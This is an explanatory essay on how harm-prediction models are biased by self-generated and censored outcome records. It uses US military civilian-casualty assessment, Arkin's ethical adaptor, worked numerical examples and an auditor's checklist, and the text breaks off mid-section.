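# Learning harm models from self-generated and censored outcome feedback

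## What a harm model learns from its own actions

A harm model is a function that predicts the harm an action will do in given circumstances. The prediction may be a probability, such as a 5% chance that a strike injures a civilian, or an amount, such as the expected number of injuries. A bank's model of which loans will default has a similar form, and much of the theory comes from lending, bail and hiring, where people have long recorded decisions and their results.

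The harm model predicts harm, and a separate rule, called the policy, determines how the system acts in given circumstances. The policy can be deterministic, such as acting wherever the predicted chance of harm is below 10%, or random, such as acting at nine in ten sites of a certain kind, chosen by lot. The outcome record then stores the circumstances, the system's action, and any harm found afterwards. Developers can refit the harm model to this record, and the new predictions change what the policy does next.

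The loop is attractive because nobody has to stage harmful events to obtain training data, and because the model can keep up as conditions change. Its weakness is that the model learns from self-generated data, meaning records that exist only because the system acted, so the system's policy determines what they cover. Even for the actions it did take, someone has to find the harm and record it. Ordinary weather forecasting doesn't have this weakness, because a gauge measures the rain whatever the forecast was, and bad forecasts can be detected.

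### Three faults in the record

Some outcomes never occur because the system did not take the action that would have produced them. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives this example along with bail and hiring. A court cannot observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on release, and an employer cannot observe how a rejected candidate would have worked. This is usually called the selective labels problem, because outcomes are seen only for cases that received one of the possible decisions.

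*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) formalizes this problem. X is the recorded circumstances, Y is the outcome, and D = 1 is the decision that lets the outcome be seen. The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome for any case with those circumstances. A model trained on the observed cases estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among cases that somebody chose to act on. The two are equal if the decision is independent of the outcome among cases with the same X. They can differ if, for example, a loan officer acted on something noticed in the interview but not recorded in the file. For circumstances in which nobody chose to act, there are no observed outcomes and the model can only extrapolate.

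This kind of extrapolation is hard to detect. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied data from the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which of more than 15,000 calls a year to investigate. The data show whether a child went into care within 730 days only for investigated calls. In a version of the data with partly invented labels, a model trained on the investigated calls did not generalize to calls that staff had confidently and correctly turned away. This failure appeared only when the researchers added the turned-away calls to the test set, using the staff's judgement in place of the missing outcomes. In the county's real data, the model and the staff mostly agreed about such calls, so the problem is not equally severe everywhere, but a developer who tests only on observed outcomes cannot tell which situation applies.

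Other outcomes, called censored outcomes, occur but do not reach the record. Wei notes in passing that police discover crimes only in the areas where they are deployed, so a theft on an unpatrolled street may go unrecorded. A sufficiently thorough search could still find the theft, because it has a victim and perhaps a witness, whereas a refused loan has no repayment to find. The detection rate is the share of actual harms of a given kind that the record contains.

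Sometimes the person who reports an outcome has an interest in what is recorded. For example, a customer who returns a hire car to an unattended lot may fill in the damage form alone, knowing about a scrape on the door and that they will pay for it if they report it. Better lighting in the lot would help a neutral inspector find the scrape, but would do very little to make the customer report it. An interest can also lead to over-reporting, as when the hire firm charges a customer for a scrape that was there before the hire.

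A low casualty count does not by itself show whether casualties went undetected or unreported. Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 article on American air strikes, says that official estimates tend to be too low and independent ones can be too high, and it attributes both errors to the difficulty of detecting casualties. A less charitable reader could attribute the same pattern to self-interest. The distinction matters because spending money on sensors will not fix a reluctance to report.

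### A blank is not a "no harm"

A censored outcome may appear in the data as a blank field or as the entry "no harm". Many databases default to "no harm". For example, an unticked casualties box on a form becomes a zero when someone exports the table.

When the software leaves an unchecked outcome blank, an analyst can at least count the unchecked cases, compare them with the rest, and consider how bad they might be. If it records "no harm" instead, the analyst can't tell the false entries from the true ones. The false entries also enter the training data as evidence of safety, so each missed harm lowers the model's predictions, whereas a blank would not affect them. Auditors should therefore find out early what the software records for unchecked cases.

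### Prediction and record in military practice

Armed forces have names for two of the steps in the loop. A collateral damage estimate (CDE) is the prediction, before a strike, of harm to civilians and civilian objects. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*, planners examine the possible effects of various weapons and recommend ways to lessen the damage, using inputs that include population density. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure. Battle damage assessment (BDA) is the estimate, after a strike, of what the strike did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019) lists BDA, collateral damage assessment and munitions effectiveness assessment as separate components, so BDA in this narrow sense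 concerns the target. Roboticists have used the term more widely to include civilian harm, which a harm model also needs to cover.

Sources disagree about whether the military checks its estimates of civilian harm against what strikes actually do. Just Security states that nobody had ever calibrated the formal collateral damage estimation (CDE) process against real-world data, although a Joint Staff study had called for such validation in 2010. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with weapons and strike analysis. Both statements could be true, since the Pentagon could revise the method using data on how weapons perform without ever comparing predicted with actual civilian deaths. But calibration would only be as good as the casualty counts behind it. Just Security describes a "vicious cycle" in which undercounts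 after strikes accompany underestimates before them, but it presents this as a presumption, without measurements. Such a cycle doesn't require machine learning, because commanders who hear of few casualties will come to expect few.

### An early design: the ethical adaptor

Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a machine version of the comparison. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presents a prototype that uses a variable named "guilt" to alter a robot's behaviour while it is operating. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) gives a fuller account and states that the word refers to a number and does not imply that the robot feels anything.

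The adaptor works alongside the ethical governor, which checks each proposed use of force against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If a strike passes these checks, the governor searches over weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination likely to neutralise the target with little collateral damage. The estimator it uses in this search is a harm model, and its output is in effect a CDE. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that the field generally credits Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning.

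After every weapon release the robot carries out a BDA, using its own sensors, reports from human commanders and any other intelligence. It considers three types of damage: noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and structural damage to civilian property. Write d̂ᵢ for the predicted damage of type i, dᵢ for the assessed damage and tᵢ for a tolerance. Guilt accrues when

dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

that is, when assessed damage exceeds predicted damage by more than the tolerance. Direct criticism from a human operator can also raise it. The amount added after engagement j is

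Guiltⱼ = aⱼ (βⱼ − θ), where βⱼ = Σₖ σₖ βⱼₖ + τ

The βⱼₖ are four measures of what went wrong, the σₖ are their weights, τ is an operator's input, and θ is a threshold set for the robot at the start of the mission. The factor aⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the mission becomes more important. In the demonstration it was 1 for low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same deaths added half as much guilt when military necessity was high as when it was low.

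The adaptor adds each amount to a running total, V, which can only rise during a mission unless an operator overrides it. Each class of weapon has a limit, and more destructive classes have lower limits. When V exceeds a class's limit, the adaptor disables that class. When V reaches its maximum, the adaptor disables every weapon. The robot can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until an operator intervenes or people complete an after-action review.

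In one simulated mission an unmanned rotorcraft carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive structural damage. Ground forces nearby then discover two dead noncombatants, and the robot itself perceives a badly damaged civilian building. The calculation is

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

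The terms stand for friendly casualties (there were none, but any would bring maximum guilt), noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and excess structural damage. The third term contains a 1, although two people died, because Arkin and colleagues score the underestimate as "a single magnitude". They call all the weights arbitrary placeholders. The total is high enough to disable the bombs. In a second engagement, the robot's missiles kill more noncombatants, V reaches its maximum of 100, and the robot loses its remaining weapons.

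This feedback loop changes the policy but not the damage estimator, which has just been wrong and would make the same prediction at the next similar site. Arkin and colleagues intended the after-action review to supply new prohibitions for later missions, but had not implemented it. They defend the design by arguing that a robot able to lay down its arms after an unexpected result is better than one that cannot. This seems right, within limits, because the adaptor can make the robot more cautious without an accurate model, though it does need an accurate dᵢ. In the simulated mission, ground forces found the dead. Without them, the robot would have had evidence only of the damaged building, and the same formula would have given 0.75 × 25 = 18.75.

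The other two faults are also present. Once the adaptor disables the bombs, the robot gathers no further evidence about them. People on the robot's own side also provide part of the assessment, and they may prefer to keep its weapons available.

### The running example

In an invented example, a system receives 10,000 proposed actions, 6,000 at open-ground sites and 4,000 at buildings. For simplicity, each action either does harm or does not. Acting does harm 5% of the time on open ground and 20% of the time at buildings. The policy acts at 90% of open-ground sites and 30% of building sites, choosing at random within each type. The record contains 80% of the harms on open ground and 10% of those at buildings. Every undetected harm enters the record as "no harm", and there are no false alarms.

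| | Open ground | Buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Not taken, so no outcome | 600 | 2,800 | 3,400 |
| Actions taken | 5,400 | 1,200 | 6,600 |
| Harms done | 270 | 240 | 510 |
| Harms recorded | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| Harms entered as "no harm" | 54 | 216 | 270 |
| True harm rate of actions taken | 5% | 20% | 7.7% |
| Recorded harm rate | 4% | 2% | 3.6% |

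Buildings are four times as dangerous as open ground, but the recorded rates make them look half as dangerous. A harm model fitted to this record would predict a 2% harm rate for buildings, and a policy that relied on it would tend to act there more often.

The detection rates are made up, but the gap between them has a plausible cause. Just Security points out that video of a strike on a building may show several civilians killed but not dozens more under the rubble. The arithmetic would be the same if the crews saw the dead and chose not to report them.

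Selective action and missed harms both lower the recorded harm rate. If the system had acted at all 10,000 sites, it would have done harm in 11% of cases. Because it mostly avoided buildings, the true rate among the actions it took is 7.7%, and missed harms reduce the recorded rate to 3.6%. Within each kind of site, the system chose where to act at random, which leaves fewer cases to learn from but does not bias the harm rate. Open ground looks more dangerous than buildings entirely because of the difference in detection. With no false alarms, a recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate, so the order reverses whenever detection on open ground is better by a larger factor than buildings are more dangerous. Here, harms on open ground are eight times as likely to be detected, while buildings are only four times as dangerous. With open-ground detection at 80%, detection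 at buildings would have to exceed 20% for buildings to look more dangerous.

Recording "no harm" where nobody looked also lowers the estimated harm rate in this example. Suppose the 10% arose because inspectors visited 120 of the 1,200 building sites, picked at random, and found every harm there. They would find 24. If the other 1,080 entries were blank, an analyst would divide 24 by 120 and get the true rate of 20%. If those entries were zeros, the analyst would divide 24 by 1,200 and get 2%.

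## Tracing how a harm becomes a recorded outcome

The record in the running example contains only 10% of the harms at buildings. An auditor can't tell from that figure alone what to repair, because the missing harms may have gone unseen, or witnesses may have reported them and an official may have rejected the reports. The auditor can find out by following one harm at a time from the event to the training data and checking each stage for anything that could remove it.

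American assessment of civilian casualties is a useful case for learning the method because researchers have described its stages in detail. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) reports a study that Congress required, the Pentagon sponsored, and RAND and CNA carried out. The team interviewed more than 80 officials, planners, operators and staff of non-governmental organisations, collected over 3,000 assessments and related documents, and analysed a random sample. Some of this material is not public, so outsiders can't check how the team interpreted particular cases.

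The process begins when someone in the military notices possible harm or an outsider reports it. Staff in a civilian casualty cell compare the date, time and place with the military's operations. If they find no American action nearby, or conclude that a partner's forces were responsible, they may stop there. Otherwise they compile a credibility assessment from video, strike logs, chat logs and any other evidence they can get. An official then decides whether American or coalition action more likely than not injured or killed civilians.

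A harm has to pass every stage to reach the record, so the detection rate for any kind of site is a product:

detection rate = P(noticed) × P(matched to a logged action, if noticed) × P(accepted, if matched) × P(stored, if accepted)

These invented figures would produce the 10% at buildings in the running example:

| Stage | Harms remaining | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | 240 | |
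| Someone notices or reports it | 60 | 25% |
| Staff match it to a logged action | 48 | 80% |
| An official accepts it | 24 | 50% |
| The entry reaches the training data | 24 | 100% |

Perfect matching would raise the number of recorded harms from 24 to 30. Instead, accepting every matched harm would raise it from 24 to 48. If someone noticed all 240 harms and the same share passed each later step, the record would contain 96. Those shares might well change, because a harm noticed on video comes with evidence that an official will readily accept.

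Totals for real strikes suggest that many civilian deaths are missed somewhere between the strike and the military's count. For 2019, McNerney and colleagues compare a military count of 21 civilian deaths in Syria with outside estimates of 490 to 1,118, and a military count of 108 in Afghanistan with a United Nations figure of 559. Outside estimates can be too high, but gaps this large make each stage worth examining.

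### Whether anyone was looking

Surveillance aircraft were in heavy demand during Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The same aircraft had to find targets, follow friendly troops, support troops in combat and assess strikes. McNerney and colleagues found that analysts assessing a strike generally asked whether it had achieved its military purpose. Once commanders considered a mission complete, attention moved to the next objective unless someone reported civilian harm. Without such a report, a strike could therefore go largely unexamined for civilian casualties.

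Ground troops can fill some of this gap. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the American military, says in PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* that the 100,000 troops once in Afghanistan "were basically sensors". They could go to the site of a strike and find out what had happened. The United States had no comparable force in Iraq and Syria, so it probably detected a smaller share of civilian casualties there, even though its aircraft and cameras were as good or better.

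Detection rates can also change within one war. Lewis's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), written for the Joint Staff's Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis division, reports that reliable numbers for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the conflict. Getting them took reporting procedures, new policies and a dedicated staff. A harm model trained on records from 2006 to 2011 would pool years with very different detection rates, and its estimates of danger could rise only because more of the harm was being counted.

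### What video can show

The best-known measurement of this stage comes from Afghanistan in 2010. In 19 of 21 cases, assessments based on air video missed civilian casualties that ground investigators later found. McNerney and colleagues cite the result secondhand, and The Intercept (2020) describes the result's source as an unpublished internal Defense Department study.

The 21 cases include only strikes where someone investigated on the ground and found casualties. If investigators went mainly where residents disputed an aircrew's clean report, the sample would overstate how often video misses casualties. Even if the cases were independent and representative, 2 detections in 21 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 30% for video's detection rate. An auditor can reasonably conclude that a clean video is weak evidence of safety, but it would be a mistake to divide every recorded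 harm rate by 0.095 (2/21).

Buildings are a large part of the reason, because rubble hides the dead from the camera. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul. The bomb also set off explosives planted by Islamic State, according to the Pentagon's account in Defense Daily, and more than 100 civilians died. Iraqi and American forces had watched the building closely but said they did not know that civilians were sheltering there. Finding the bodies on the lowest floors required a site visit, and identifying them required conversations with relatives, according to The Intercept. McNerney and colleagues say that such visits were rare in that campaign.

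An aircrew who mistake the civilians they killed for fighters will not report civilian casualties, even if the bodies are clearly visible on the screen. A 2018 Joint Staff review concluded that the military's procedure for identifying targets did not increase the risk to civilians. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon review of civilian casualties resulting from United States operations* recounts that two members of the study group disagreed and called misidentification a main cause of civilian casualties. If they were right, some of the missing civilian deaths are already recorded as enemy deaths, which also inflates the apparent success of the strikes.

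### Who reports the harm

The same review supplies the main evidence on where reports come from. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered it in December 2017. According to the Department of Defense, it covered civilian casualties from American air and artillery strikes between 2015 and 2017 in the areas of Central Command and Africa Command.

McNerney and colleagues quote two of its results. The reviewers examined 191 incidents from Inherent Resolve that the military had accepted as credible, and military sources had identified all but 23 of them. Yet reports from outside supplied 58% of all the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified for 2015 to 2017. Suppose that both results cover the same incidents, and that the outside reports behind the 58% concern only those 23. The average outside incident then has 0.58/23 of all the casualties and the average military one 0.42/168,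 so the ratio of their sizes is

(0.58 ÷ 23) ÷ (0.42 ÷ 168) ≈ 10

Incidents known only from outside reports would be about ten times as large on average. This estimate may not hold, because the 191 incidents belong to one operation and the 58% may cover several. The ratio would be smaller if outside reports also supplied casualties for incidents the military had found itself. McNerney and colleagues also explain the figures by a difference in incident size. They say the military is good at finding small incidents in the open or in vehicles, but worse at finding incidents in buildings, which tend to kill many more people.

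On the same assumption, the military found 88% of the incidents and 42% of the casualties. This difference matters when a model predicts the amount of harm. If, in the running example, each recorded harm at a building injured one person and each unrecorded harm injured three, the record would contain 24 of 240 harmful actions (10%) but only 24 of 672 injured people (3.6%). A correction based on the 10% figure would leave the predicted number of injuries far too low.

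Military sources found 88% of incidents in this review, while video had missed casualties in 19 of 21 Afghan cases, but the two figures have different denominators. The Afghan study started from casualties that ground investigators had found. The review's 191 incidents had already passed a credibility test that relied heavily on the military's own information, so incidents without such information were less likely to be included. Neither figure is a detection rate for all harms, because both denominators leave out harms that nobody found.

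Statisticians call data missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Strikes on buildings create this problem. An analyst who knows which strikes hit buildings can analyze them separately, and can also separate out the buildings that collapsed, because video shows a collapse. But the number of people in the basement remains unknown, and the error in the count grows with that number. A count of zero, which is correct for an empty basement, is wrong by a hundred if a hundred people were inside.

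Unlike video, outside reports probably cover large incidents better than small ones, because a large incident leaves more relatives and neighbours to report it and attracts more journalists. They are therefore valuable for finding harms that video misses. But a record that combines both sources may cover small incidents in the open and notorious disasters well while missing incidents in between, such as a family of four under a collapsed house in a district without telephone service.

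### Matching the report to an action

A true report of harm still won't be recorded if staff can't connect it to their own side's actions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *11 strikes, 117 people dead, 70 children killed* (2020) describes a strike on a house in Afghanistan. An American spokesperson said a review of all operational material had found "no connections" to the claimed casualties. The journalists took coordinates from the metadata of photographs, and satellite images showed damage there consistent with a strike. Experts identified a weapon fragment as part of a guidance kit that only the American military could use in Afghanistan.

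McNerney and colleagues found several ways a search could fail, although the excerpted facts of one case don't show why that search failed. Staff sometimes typed strikes into the log by hand from the responsible unit's reports. The civilian casualty cell for Inherent Resolve asked whoever had authorised a strike for information, although the air unit often had better data. Some of the cell's members had no access to the classified network that held the official combat assessments. When the military replaced the system that stored strike video, one official had to fly to another country to collect a hard copy of the database. An operator told the researchers that data was certainly missing but couldn't say how much.

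The gaps were largest for strikes in defence of troops under fire. Planned strikes came with an intelligence file, a choice of weapon and a collateral damage estimate (CDE). These urgent strikes often did not, and the cell had the most difficulty finding video and damage assessments for them. If urgent strikes are also more dangerous to civilians, the log has the least data on the strikes that are most important for training the harm model.

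Matching can also take a lot of work. After one intense series of coalition and Iraqi strikes, a team of ten worked solely on reconstructing three days of coalition strikes in sequence to establish whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building. Different levels of command had used different mapping systems, designed for making decisions at the time. A less determined search might have found no match, and a reader of the database could not have distinguished that result from a false allegation.

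Staff sometimes identify the right strike but exclude the harm from their records because another force carried it out. In Iraq, the cell forwarded incidents that appeared to be the work of Iraqi forces to the Iraqis and did not follow them up. That is reasonable if the purpose is to count casualties caused by American forces. But a developer who wants to know what happens when partners act on an American system's advice needs to count those incidents as outcomes too.

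### The credibility test

Officials interpret "more likely than not" as a probability of 51%, but McNerney and colleagues found that they often applied a stricter test, particularly for strikes on buildings. They knew that the military had hit the building and that someone had reported casualties there, but judged the report not credible because military images showed no casualties. In effect, they required the images to show casualties, which such images often cannot do.

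A calculation with invented figures shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that an outside report, taken with everything else known, makes civilian harm 60% likely before anyone checks the video. Suppose also that video would reveal 80% of harms on open ground and 10% of those in buildings, and never shows harm that didn't happen. If the video is clean, the probability of harm on open ground falls to

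(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 23%

For a building it falls only to

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 57%

An official who applied the stated standard would reject the report from open ground and accept the one from the building.

A strike in Raqqa, Syria, in March 2017 followed the stricter pattern. American forces hit a school that they believed about 30 Islamic State fighters were using. The military had no image confirming later reports of civilian deaths and judged them not credible. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people and found that civilians had been living in the school and that few had survived. The military reversed its decision after receiving this evidence. McNerney and colleagues also found cases in which the military reversed itself after finding more of its own video. They credit the military's willingness to reconsider, but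 conclude that its usual practice systematically undercounts casualties.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's 2018 Civilian Casualties Report* argues that the "more likely than not" standard is itself too demanding for a report meant to cover all reasonably suspected casualties. The two criticisms call for different remedies, since better training might help officials apply the 51% threshold correctly but would not bring in a case with a probability of 40%. Any threshold is a problem for a harm model because it turns a probability into a yes or a no. If ten cases each have a 40% probability of harm, the expected number of harms is four, but the 51% threshold records none.

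Many cases fail the test. CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the region, counted 28,783 coalition strikes between August 2014 and December 2017, with 1,820 reports of possible civilian casualties, of which it had found 220 credible. It explained that a "non-credible" finding often indicates a lack of evidence and is not meant to rule out harm. Another 406 reports were still open. A developer who coded everything except the credible reports as "no harm" would get about 0.8 harmful incidents per 100 strikes. This coding would treat the open cases, the cases without enough evidence and the strikes nobody had reported on as equally safe.

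### Storage and the missing calibration

The military may learn nothing from a harm even after accepting that it occurred. The cells collect information on each incident and decide whether it is credible, but McNerney and colleagues found no part of the Pentagon with the staff or capability to analyse the cases together over time. Investigators treated each incident as a separate event, and the people involved often never saw the result. Commands also had no settled way to transfer the files when an operation ended. The headquarters in Afghanistan had passed on only some of its casualty data as American forces withdrew.

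Special Operations Command had built a better system, which links each strike to what its planners knew beforehand, including the CDE. A developer likewise needs to link each outcome to its prediction to check whether the prediction was right.

The 2018 Just Security article on the uncalibrated CDE process, which Larry Lewis co-wrote, proposed a study comparing estimates with results across many strikes. Correcting any overestimates of harm would let commanders act more freely, and correcting any underestimates would protect civilians. But a study that relied on existing records would carry their undercounts into the predictions. In the running example, it would replace a correct prediction of 20% for buildings with the recorded 2%.

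The pairs of estimates and outcomes available for calibration would also be a biased sample. Before the Mosul strike, planners skipped even an informal collateral damage estimate (CDE) because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The hundred deaths therefore have no formal estimate to be compared with. A calibration study limited to strikes with complete files would leave out many urgent ones.

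The Pentagon has since changed its rules, but it is less clear that its practice has changed. The 2019 version of the Joint Chiefs' combat assessment instruction requires commanders to do a collateral damage assessment, which had been optional, and analysts compare the result with the CDE. Early in 2021, however, McNerney and colleagues found no additional emphasis on identifying civilian casualties during combat assessment. In January of that year, Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon had released no information on how well its estimation software, DCiDE, helped reduce civilian casualties. Lewis told the publication that this kind of work had no office responsible for it and no dedicated resources.

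### Staff and rules since 2021

By early 2021, the Pentagon had made progress on some of the 2018 review's other recommendations. Staff in several commands were searching social media and the news for reports of casualties, and the Pentagon had opened a web page where outsiders could submit them. It had not yet adopted a process for searching a wider area and period when matching reports, and it was still debating whether to publish ranges instead of single counts. The European and Indo-Pacific commands, which would direct a war against Russia or China, had no civilian casualty cells.

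The Pentagon then adopted an action plan on civilian harm in August 2022, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and issued a department-wide instruction in December 2023. In early 2025 American news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close the centre and the policy office responsible for this work. The news reports do not establish how many assessors remained in 2026 or how far commands still followed the instruction, but they give an auditor reason to treat 2025 as a possible break in the data. If recorded casualties fall after that date, the auditor can use the numbers of casualty reports received and assessments opened to help judge whether strikes became safer or fewer people were checking.

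The Department of War (the Pentagon) counts only casualties attributed to American-operated weapons in its 2025 annual report. The count includes casualties from a bomb dropped by an American aircraft, even if a foreign controller guided the strike, but excludes those from a partner's bomb, even if American intelligence or software helped choose the target.

### A checklist for any outcome record

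An auditor can apply the same method to hire cars, loans or the actions of a software agent. These checks cover the stages above and the joins between them:

1. Choose several harms known from outside the system and look for each in the training data. For every one that is missing, find the stage at which it disappeared.
2. For each kind of case, find what share of actions anyone checked afterwards, how they checked, and how soon.
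3. List the harms that each method of checking would miss even when it worked perfectly. Photographs of a returned hire car, for example, won't show a damaged gearbox.
4. Count the harms that each source found alone and those that several sources found. Do this by incident and by amount of harm.
5. Test the action log against a separate list, such as fuel, payment or ammunition records. Search again for a sample of unmatched reports, using a wider area and period.
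6. Find out whose actions the record leaves out, including partners and customers who act on the system's advice.
7. Read a sample of rejected reports. Separate those with evidence against harm from those with no evidence either way, and ask whether the evidence demanded could have existed.
8. Make sure that "checked, no harm", "not checked", "still open" and "rejected for lack of evidence" have different codes, and that they remain different after export.
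9. Check that each outcome carries the prediction made before the action and the version of the policy that chose it. Compare the cases that lack a prediction with the rest.
10. Reverse one decision in a test copy of the database and see whether the correction reaches the next training run.
11. Mark the dates on which staff, sensors, forms or standards of proof changed, and estimate detection rates separately on either side of them.

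## What happens when the model updates without correction

Before deploying a system that refits its harm model to an uncorrected record, developers can simulate the feedback loop in a spreadsheet. The simulation needs true harm rates and detection rates. Nobody knows these for the real system, so developers have to assume values and then try others.

### Simulating the loop

One round has five steps:

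1. Apply the policy to the proposed actions and count the actions of each kind.
2. Multiply each count by the true harm rate to get the harms done.
3. Multiply the harms done by the detection rate to get the harms recorded.
4. Divide the harms recorded by the actions taken to get the refitted model's predictions.
5. Let the policy respond to those predictions, and return to step 1.

In the running example, the first round produces a model that predicts harm at 4% of open-ground sites and 2% of buildings. Suppose the system has a fixed workload of 6,600 actions and prioritizes the sites with the lowest predicted harm. It now acts at all 4,000 buildings and takes the remaining 2,600 actions on open ground.

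| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on open ground | 5,400 | 2,600 |
| Actions at buildings | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Harms done on open ground (5%) | 270 | 130 |
| Harms done at buildings (20%) | 240 | 800 |
| **Harms done, total** | **510** | **930** |
| Harms recorded on open ground (80% of those done) | 216 | 104 |
| Harms recorded at buildings (10% of those done) | 24 | 80 |
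| **Harms recorded, total** | **240** | **184** |

Recorded harms fall by 23% while actual harms rise by 82%. Each action that moves from open ground to a building adds 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 actual harms and removes 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 recorded harms, and 2,800 actions have moved. In a gradual rollout, the same changes would happen in smaller steps, so the recorded total would appear to improve every month.

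Refitting the model again changes nothing, because 104/2,600 is still 4% and 80/4,000 is still 2%. The model also forecast the recorded total correctly, since 2,600 × 4% + 4,000 × 2% = 184. The average squared error of its predictions, measured against the record, falls from 0.035 to 0.027, because outcomes that are nearly always "no harm" are easy to predict. A developer who checked only the record would conclude that the model had improved.

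When the detection rate at buildings rises above 20%, buildings start to look more dangerous than open ground, and the number of harms drops abruptly. At 19% detection, the system still causes 930 harms. At 21%, it acts at all 6,000 open-ground sites and only 600 buildings, and causes 420 harms.

The outcome also depends on the policy's design. A policy that has no fixed workload and acts wherever the predicted chance of harm is below 10% would cause 300 harms with a correct model, because it would act only on open ground. With the uncorrected model, it would act at all 10,000 sites and cause 1,100 harms. The number of recorded harms would rise from 240 to 320 because the system acts more often, but the recorded rate would still fall from 3.6% to 3.2%.

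### Giving up too soon

Updating can also make a system too cautious. Suppose the policy tries each new kind of site ten times and stops for good if it finds two or more harms. For a kind whose true harm rate is 5%, with perfect detection, the chance of stopping is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − (10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹) = 1 − 0.599 − 0.315 ≈ 8.6%

where the subtracted terms are the chances of no harm and of exactly one. Out of 1,000 such kinds of site, the system would wrongly abandon about 86. Their average recorded harm rate would be 21%, four times the true rate, and it would stay there because the system takes no more actions that could lower it.

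If a kind of site does unusually well in its first ten tries, the system keeps acting there and the estimate moves towards 5%. The system therefore corrects estimates that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

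Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise adaptation protects good options that start badly, but also makes a learner persist longer with bad ones. If the policy stopped only after three harms in ten tries, it would wrongly abandon 1.2% of the kinds with a true harm rate of 5%, instead of 8.6%. But its chance of abandoning a kind with a true rate of 20% would fall from 62% to 32%.

The bias can arise even if the system only acts less often after bad outcomes, without stopping altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. The true average payoff is zero. In expectation, a first average of +1 shrinks to 2/12, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 because it is diluted by just one new observation.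 Across all learners, the final average is 0.14 standard deviations too low, and 59% of learners end below zero. Similarly, a system that acts less often at sites with a bad start will, on average, overestimate their danger.

Better statistical methods only partly solve the problem. Denrell shows that learners who use Bayes' rule, which gives small samples less weight, are right on average. But with normally distributed payoffs and prior beliefs, most of them still end up too pessimistic if they sample more when their first impression is good. The bias in simple averages fades as samples accumulate, as long as the system keeps acting.

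Sometimes the best policy accepts the risk of a permanent mistake. Wei analyses selective labels in a uniform population. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the optimal policy stops accepting once the evidence is bad enough, and its estimate then no longer changes. The policy is more lenient at first, when each acceptance provides more information. If only the long-run average matters, the optimal policy always keeps some chance of accepting. An auditor who finds that a model has abandoned a kind of site therefore needs to know how the developer weighed future benefits against present harm.

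### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Mistakes of this kind can persist in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. A system that has wrongly abandoned a kind of site fits this definition if its beliefs about the sites where it still acts are correct.

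*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an economic example. An international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other. The agency's economists see zero welfare in a country without a monopoly and an average of 3.3 in a country with one, so they recommend monopolies. If both countries refused, the investor would invest in both, and welfare would be 4 in each. The countries never refuse at the same time, so the economists' data fit their advice perfectly.

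The same paper contrasts this with a false belief that leads to action. A government that wrongly expects a new tax to raise revenue will introduce it, see revenue fall, and learn that it was wrong. On this account, false optimism about an action should be easier to correct than false pessimism.

In the running example, by contrast, the false belief that buildings are safe leads to 4,000 actions and 800 harms, but it survives because 720 of those harms are never recorded. Fudenberg and Levine assume that players observe what happens in play, and that assumption fails for a harm model with a low detection rate. The belief about buildings isn't self-confirming in their sense, because it matches the record but is wrong about the actions the system takes.

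### Which error to expect

Let p be the true harm rate for a kind of site, q the detection rate, and t the predicted rate below which the policy acts. With plenty of data and no false alarms, the prediction settles at q × p. Acting is a mistake if p is above t, and the system will keep making that mistake as long as q × p is below t. A dangerous kind of site therefore passes as safe whenever

t < p < t/q

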